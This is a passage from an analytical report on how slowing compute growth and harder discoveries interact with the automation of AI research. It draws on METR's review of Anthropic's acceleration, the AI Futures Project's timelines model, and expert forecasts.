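The threshold of 2 for all inputs is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 1 for labour, because labour carries half the weight and r for labour is therefore half of r for all inputs. At exactly 2, progress accelerates only because compute is still growing.

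These figures assume that labour and experiments substitute for each other moderately well (σ = 1). The evidence allows anything from easy substitution to none:

| Substitution | Share of earlier pace at r = 1 | At r = 1.5 | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (σ below 1) | 26% | 32% | Impossible while discoveries get harder |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 39% | 90% | r above 2 |
| Easy (σ above 1) | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | r above 1 |

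If substitution is poor, experiments eventually determine the pace of progress, and automation doesn't raise the long-run rate. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about r.

### The burst after automation

Before progress settles at its long-run rate, the sudden increase in labour could cause a burst. Suppose that labour rises 1,000-fold on the day when AI takes over research, roughly the difference between thousands of people and millions of AI researchers. With moderate substitution and equal weights, research effort rises about 32-fold. If λ and β are both 1, and compute growth slows to 1.4-fold a year on the same day, progress develops like this:

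| Year after automation | Progress, in years at the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| Long run | 0.4 |

AI would stay ahead of the old trend for about four and a half years, even though r is too low for a lasting acceleration and compute has slowed sharply. An observer during the first year might well call this an intelligence explosion, but a year later progress would be slower than the old pace.

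If labour substitutes poorly for computing power, the burst would be small. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, and the eventual gain equals about three months of progress at the old pace. Limits on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel would also shrink the burst, because such limits should matter most when labour increases 1,000-fold.

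### When AI can do only part of the research

So far we have assumed that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, the feedback from better AI to faster research is weaker. Suppose that experiments have half the weight in research effort, and AI and people have a quarter each. Better AI then increases only AI's quarter, so acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 4.

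Cunningham and colleagues show how partial automation could produce a "growth spurt" that fades. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, so A rises 1.8-fold. Even if the process needed no compute at all, A would only double. AI seems most likely to help with work whose results it can check easily, such as making inference more efficient, and less likely to help design new architectures.

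They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with optimising algorithms from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs. AI could become far better at optimisation without getting much better at messier work. In that case, algorithmic efficiency would improve faster while economic growth stayed the same. However, a narrow system might eventually discover a way of learning that improves AI's other capabilities too.

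The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, expects fewer obstacles. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI recently became so good at, because a program can check the results and because combining ideas from neighbouring fields brings many easy gains. He adds that an automated researcher works about ten times as fast as a person and never stops, so it could do about 50 times as much work in a week.

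Making each AI researcher faster has a separate benefit from adding more of them, because it shortens reasoning that has to happen in sequence. But it doesn't shorten a training run, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed on exactly the research questions that no program could score. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research resembles mathematics.

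People may not remain a bottleneck for long, since the share of research that AI can do keeps rising. Chan and colleagues cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), who found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. But Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

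### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have turned the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into something a company could measure. It is the product of three numbers:

(r for all inputs) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (rise in the index from better algorithms) > 1

Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If r for all inputs is 1, making algorithms 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

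Anthropic's engineers estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a productivity increase of about 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

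The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and making engineers four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments. But the effect of an extra point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 would understate the current effect.

The threshold is also uncertain because it is inversely proportional to r. If r is 2.1, as Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough. If r is 0.4, the threshold is almost 40%.

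Naam is more sceptical and concludes that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. By comparison, 15% is only about 1.7 times 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method that can produce a gap as large as Naam's. It uses estimates of how many additional AI researchers an increase in capability is worth and what share of its research budget a company spends on running them. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If running them takes a tenth of research spending, one point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, which is a tenth to a fifth of what is needed.

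To reach 15%, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers even with the higher estimate, and their entire research budgets with the lower one. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share, but the 100-fold rise in OpenAI's internal coding inference suggests it is growing fast.

All three estimates come from weak data. They all imply that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, unless r is near the top of its range, but they don't show how soon it could become self-sustaining.

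### Adding chips and money to the loop

The fastest feedback loop runs through software alone, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two slower loops, in which AI helps design better chips and helps build more factories to make them. If software improvements aren't enough to cause an acceleration, software and chip design together might be. Forethought considers an eventual acceleration very likely if AI also increases chip production.

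These loops matter because they act on the cause of a compute slowdown. With full automation, moderate substitution and r = 1, compute growth of about 2.4-fold a year would restore the old pace, compared with 3.7-fold without automation. But new chip designs and factories take years, so the loops would do little in the first years after automation.

Another feedback loop, through revenue, is already operating. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes models better. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating.

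Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out how to combine loops of this kind. In their framework, several inputs grow at once, and each can speed up the others' growth. They put these effects into a matrix, and the whole system accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined feedback, exceeds 1.

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the condition is that the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1. These are the software loop, the loop in which revenue buys training compute and data, and the loop in which revenue buys compute for research. If their strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, each loop would fade on its own, but together they accelerate because the strengths add up to 1.1.

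By this measure, the software loop has a strength of 0.6 using the rough 9% figure and 0.1 to 0.2 using Naam's estimate. Revenue allows a crude guess for the other two loops. If revenue triples while effective compute grows 13.5-fold, each 1% of effective compute brings about 0.4% more revenue, so the training loop has a strength of about 0.4. The research loop adds roughly 0.3 if r is 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research effort. The total is about 1.3 with the 9% figure and 0.8 to 0.9 with Naam's estimate.

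That guess assumes better models caused all of the revenue growth, but some came from customers who would have adopted AI anyway. It also describes companies whose share of the economy can still grow. Once spending reaches its ceiling, the loops depend on how much AI raises total output.

So far AI seems to have had little effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The investment loop is therefore strong now, but it would weaken at about the time a spending ceiling slowed compute, unless AI had a much larger effect on the economy by then.

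### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much research AI does:

| Measure | Value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits in January 2025 | Chan and colleagues |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | 26% in August 2026, from about 1% in March | Chan and colleagues |
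| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Self-reported productivity gain of technical workers in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Length of OpenAI research task that AI completes unaided 80% of the time | About 15 minutes, January to July 2026 | Naam |

The 26% comes from an automation index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. A rise from 1% to 26% within months is remarkable, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people providing high-level supervision can still make the most important decisions. Naam points out that in the same data, AI collaborated on or led over 90% of research tasks but completed none fully autonomously.

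Naam considers the 15-minute figure even more important. On standard tests, he expects a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol to complete four-hour tasks, which are 16 times as long, 80% of the time. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. July's results were about the same as the average for January to July.

That flat trend is good evidence against rapid progress towards full automation if the tasks stayed equally difficult, but they may not have. Researchers who trust a model with more of their work probably give it harder tasks, so its success rate could stay flat while it became more useful.

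None of these measures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") reports that Anthropic estimated this speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5. Neither figure established that the pace had doubled.

### METR's review of Anthropic

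On 5 November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside estimate. From 12 August to 29 October its staff examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

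Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate includes three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI.

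The 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Even with training compute ruled out, better data, more staff, more experiments or new methods could have caused the acceleration. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which probably paid for many more experiments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration, in which reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The start of reasoning training is enough to explain that acceleration without any automation of research.

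METR saw internal evidence that may point to AI rather than these other causes, but readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say how much AI had sped up the research.

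Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team as well. Infobae says METR's estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period METR used for comparison.

METR also saw information that pointed to a higher estimate. It reviewed the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

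Staff gave even higher estimates. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

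A twelvefold gain in labour could be consistent with a twofold gain in pace. Training compute accounted for 58% of the earlier growth in effective compute, and AI researchers don't speed up that part. To double the overall pace, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 3.4 times as fast. If labour has half the weight in research and λ is 1, twelve times the labour would make research 3.5 times as fast. But not every employee used the best model, and the polls cover October while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year, so the close match between 3.4 and 3.5 is probably a coincidence.

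The polls can be compared with the condition from Cunningham and colleagues. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, it rose by more than 15% a point as long as the newer model scored less than five points higher. Even then, the productivity gain would overstate the rise in total research effort. Outsiders don't know the two models' scores, and publishing them would be an easy way to test the loop.

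A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, because a one-time rise in researchers' productivity also speeds up progress until harder discoveries slow it again. To show that, the pace would have to keep rising with each new model, after subtracting the effect of more chips and staff. METR's staff were told that research still advances mainly through AI assistance, though they saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

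Public data don't show a similar acceleration across the industry. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady pace since September 2024. The difference could arise because Anthropic included unreleased models, used a different index, or sped up more than its competitors. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. If so, the public index should start rising faster once companies release them.

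### Which comes first

Compute growth is likely to slow in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and AI companies hope to automate research at about the same time. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months. However, it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

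If automation arrives before compute growth slows, it benefits from that growth. With r = 1, moderate substitution and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, full automation would keep long-run progress slightly above the old pace. With r = 1.5, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast as before. The new labour would also add a burst of progress on top of this, and higher revenue could postpone the spending ceiling.

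If compute slows first, the research needed for automation slows too. When automation is only half a year away at the old pace, a fall in the growth of every input to 1.4-fold a year delays it by about seven months. When it is two years away, those two years turn into about six. (Both figures use λ = β = 1 and ignore any help from AI before full automation, which would shorten the delay.)

A moderate speed-up now could therefore make a large difference later. Suppose that in late 2026 full automation was four years away at the old pace, and that compute growth slows at the end of 2028. If AI keeps progress at twice the old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, automation arrives just as compute growth slows. If progress continues at the old pace, half the work remains at the end of 2028, and automation arrives around the end of 2034.

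## How forecasters weigh the two limits

If automated research either arrives before compute growth slows or takes years longer, forecasters should put much of their probability in the next few years and spread the rest thinly over decades, a distribution that a single median date doesn't show.

### A forecast with an early peak

Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute a milestone needs, and each tenfold increase seems equally likely to be the one that reaches it. When effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, companies achieve slightly more than one tenfold increase a year. If growth slows to 1.96-fold a year, each tenfold increase takes almost three and a half years.

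The table shows how a slowdown affects a forecast, using invented probabilities only to illustrate the forecast's shape. The yearly chance is the chance of reaching the milestone in that year if nobody has reached it before. In one case, it rises to 15% and stays there. In the other, growth in inputs slows after 2030, and the yearly chance falls roughly as the pace of progress did in the earlier slowdown example.

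| Year | Yearly chance, no slowdown | Yearly chance, slowdown after 2030 | Reached by then, no slowdown | Reached by then, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| 2029 | 15% | 15% | 27% | 27% |
| 2030 | 15% | 15% | 38% | 38% |
| 2031 | 15% | 7% | 47% | 42% |
| 2032 | 15% | 5% | 55% | 45% |
| 2033 | 15% | 5% | 62% | 48% |
| 2035 | 15% | 4% | 72% | 52% |
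| 2040 | 15% | 4% | 88% | 61% |

The slowdown moves the milestone's median arrival year by only three years, from 2032 to 2035, but it moves the year by which the milestone is 90% likely from 2042 to 2074. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the chance of reaching it in the next four years is 48% without the slowdown and 19% with it.

In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading AI company by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The implied chance per year, if it has not already happened, averages about 11% between the first two dates and 3% between the last two. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project cited slower growth in compute and human labour as one reason its uncertainty spreads over so many later years.

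A forecast can have a long tail for reasons other than slowing compute growth. If forecasters don't know how hard a milestone is, each year without reaching it is evidence that it is hard, so the yearly chance of reaching it can fall even while compute grows quickly. The shape of a forecast alone therefore doesn't show how much weight the forecaster gave to compute.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI rapidly automates AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model that replaced the one behind that scenario. It includes both limits, and in the notation used here its core is:

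growth rate of A = taste × throughput / A^β

Throughput is how fast a company can run experiments, which depends on coding labour and experimental compute. Taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. β is above zero, which means discoveries get harder.

In the model's central setting, σ, which measures how easily coding labour and experimental compute replace each other, is about 0.87. Because this is below 1, extra coders eventually stop speeding up research. The group is very unsure where that limit lies, and its 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

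The model uses projections in which the leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly in later years. It doesn't account for the possibility that AI speeds up chip design or factory construction.

The old model, with its central settings, predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than full automation of coding. With Lifland's estimates, the new model predicted it in December 2031. The group attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

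| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Harder discoveries, and less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs experimental compute | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |

The old model's developers had assumed, without noticing, that discoveries don't get harder. The two limits therefore account for between two and four years of the delay, depending on how much of the first row comes from harder discoveries.

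### What the 2026 updates changed

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's median for full automation of coding became mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's became mid-2028. Time horizons had continued to grow fast, and both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the time horizon he thought full automation would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Neither change came from new evidence about compute growth or about discoveries getting harder.

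In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two other ways to predict automated coding. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is now 2, uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation around May 2028.

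If uplift were only 1.2 today, the top of the range METR measured in one study, the date would move to around May 2029. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would move to early 2030. Unlike the full model, the simple version does not include a compute slowdown. A slowdown around 2030 would hardly affect a median of 2028, but it would affect the cases in which automation takes longer than expected.

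Kokotajlo is more confident in his forecast because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the settings for all three methods and they share assumptions about compute and research. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August update also made the model simulate training runs, because a better algorithm helps only after a company has trained an AI system with it. This made the projected progress after automation somewhat slower. But the group hadn't updated its projections of compute and staff since December, and Halstead had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure.

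All three forecasters now assume that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible, without delays from things like government intervention. Their medians are therefore earlier than they would be if the forecasters allowed for such delays.

### Who expects progress to slow

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He attributes this to inefficient scaling rather than a shortage of chips. He thinks each way of using more compute needs exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains, and that companies will soon have used up the easiest increases.

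Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training, is an example. When it used only a small part of training compute, companies could increase that part very quickly without making whole training runs much larger. In early 2026, Ord thought they could increase it about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected new chips and higher spending on inference to support progress during 2026, so he predicted only a mild slowdown that year.

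Ord adds that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that a program can check, so benchmarks now overstate how much AI improves at everything else. If so, progress could already have slowed in some kinds of work without the scores showing it. He doesn't rule out a new method that would make additional compute useful again.

Rising lead times are a more direct reason to expect slower progress. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects them to make compute for experiments harder to get and eventually to slow training too. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues project in time horizons also depend on compute growing more slowly.

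The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, includes a scenario in which AI progress slows, and compares the slowdown to the one in antibiotic discovery. Researchers found most of the main classes of antibiotics by the 1960s and few new ones in the following decades. The comparison illustrates what happens when easy discoveries run out, but unlike a new antibiotic, a better AI system may help build its successor. A scenario also describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

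### Whether harder research is only a minor friction

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, takes almost the opposite view. It accepts that AI research probably gets harder, but concludes that this "seems to be perhaps only a minor friction". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as people can. The paper describes ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as more capable than large organisations of people.)

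Its argument starts from the 18-fold increase in researchers needed to sustain Moore's law since the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years. But if AI can do the research, a company can run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work. Even without moving chips, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many for the same cost after about 15 months.

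Moore's law is an easier case than AI because the research effort behind it took more than four decades to grow 18-fold. If AI research effort has tripled every year, it has grown that much every 2.6 years. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute would more than keep up, but that figure includes rising investment in chips. If effective compute grew only 1.96-fold a year, a company would have to wait more than four years to run 18 times as many AI researchers. Whether harder research slows AI progress only slightly therefore depends partly on whether compute keeps growing fast.

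The paper's argument also requires AI systems to become useful researchers before progress stops for some other reason, and it covers only the thinking involved in research. Whether more compute also speeds up experiments is a separate question, and the answer depends on the field. For AI research, that question is a large part of the dispute.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is also optimistic, concluding that the feedback from automated research is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It bases this on a comparison between the rate of software progress and the growth in the number of researchers. But like other estimates that count only researchers, it probably overstates the feedback.

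### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

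The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Together, the experts' two medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century.

These medians don't show whether the respondents expected harder research or slower compute growth to cause delays. The demanding definition or doubts about current methods could explain the late dates just as well, so citing the panel in support of either limit requires an inference about the respondents' reasons.

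The definition of AGI can affect a forecast more than anything in the forecaster's model. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, the median AI academic expected AGI in 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### Slowdowns that did not come

Predictions of a slowdown in AI as a whole have a poor record so far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns.

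Claims that AI progress was slowing became much more common in late 2024, as Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* describes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved much less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Obsolete's writer had predicted such a disappointment in June, partly because good training data was scarce.

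Simon Willison's *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. He wrote that two years without a convincing leap beyond GPT-4 suggested that adding data, parameters and training time no longer worked as well as it had.

But scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising steadily over the next two years. The sceptics may well have been right about pre-training, since OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but they were wrong to expect overall progress to slow with it. Reasoning training provided a new source of gains. Obsolete had noted that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, might offer a way forward, though perhaps an expensive one.

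In December 2025, Kokotajlo similarly thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. By April, he and his colleagues reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. It is too early to judge his prediction, which covers two years, or Ord's, which is for 2027.

Forecasters who modelled compute explicitly have also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and gave 2050 as the median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Tom Davidson's later model added AI's contribution to research and predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.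 The Forecasting Research Institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Some other forecasts have expected AI progress to come sooner than it did. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and 11 years later he changed the date to 2040. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

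These examples are good evidence that a slowdown in one method needn't slow AI as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a general compute slowdown, because the total supply of AI chips grew quickly throughout this period. Reasoning training, for example, arrived when companies had plenty of new compute to develop and run it.

### The assumption that matters most

Forecasters mostly agree that the two limits exist. They differ more in what they assume AI can contribute to research:

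| Forecast | Growth in compute | AI's contribution to research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Slows after about 2028 | None | Month-long software tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 |
| METR's simple model | Continues at current rates | Grows along existing trends | Over 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Slows in later years | Faster coding and better research taste | Coding fully automated in mid-2028 or mid-2030 |

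The second row comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. That forecast depends on compute continuing to grow at current rates until then, which most estimates of future compute make doubtful.

The forecasts use different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable. Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both assume that discoveries get harder, that research needs experiments and that compute growth slows. The main difference is that only the AI Futures Project models AI as improving the research itself.

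Research taste matters most here because it multiplies the value of every experiment in the AI Futures model. If AI chooses experiments twice as well, research effort doubles without any more chips. Progress in the model can therefore accelerate after full automation even though σ is below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, which has no separate role for taste, such acceleration is possible only if discoveries get easier. In 38% of simulations using the December version and Lifland's estimates, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of AI's effect on research take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

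Other assumptions can affect the date of a particular milestone more than either limit does. One such assumption in Kokotajlo's December forecast is how time horizons grow. His date for automated coding was 2029 if they grew at an increasing rate, 2034 if they grew exponentially, and 2030 if they grew exponentially and doubled every four months. But this assumption mainly affects when automated research begins, while taste has more influence on whether progress can stay fast once compute growth slows.

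Evidence about AI's research taste is only starting to appear. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks that test research taste. After seeing this work, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. However, those tasks have verifiable answers, and the main weakness of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested was poor judgement on questions without such answers.
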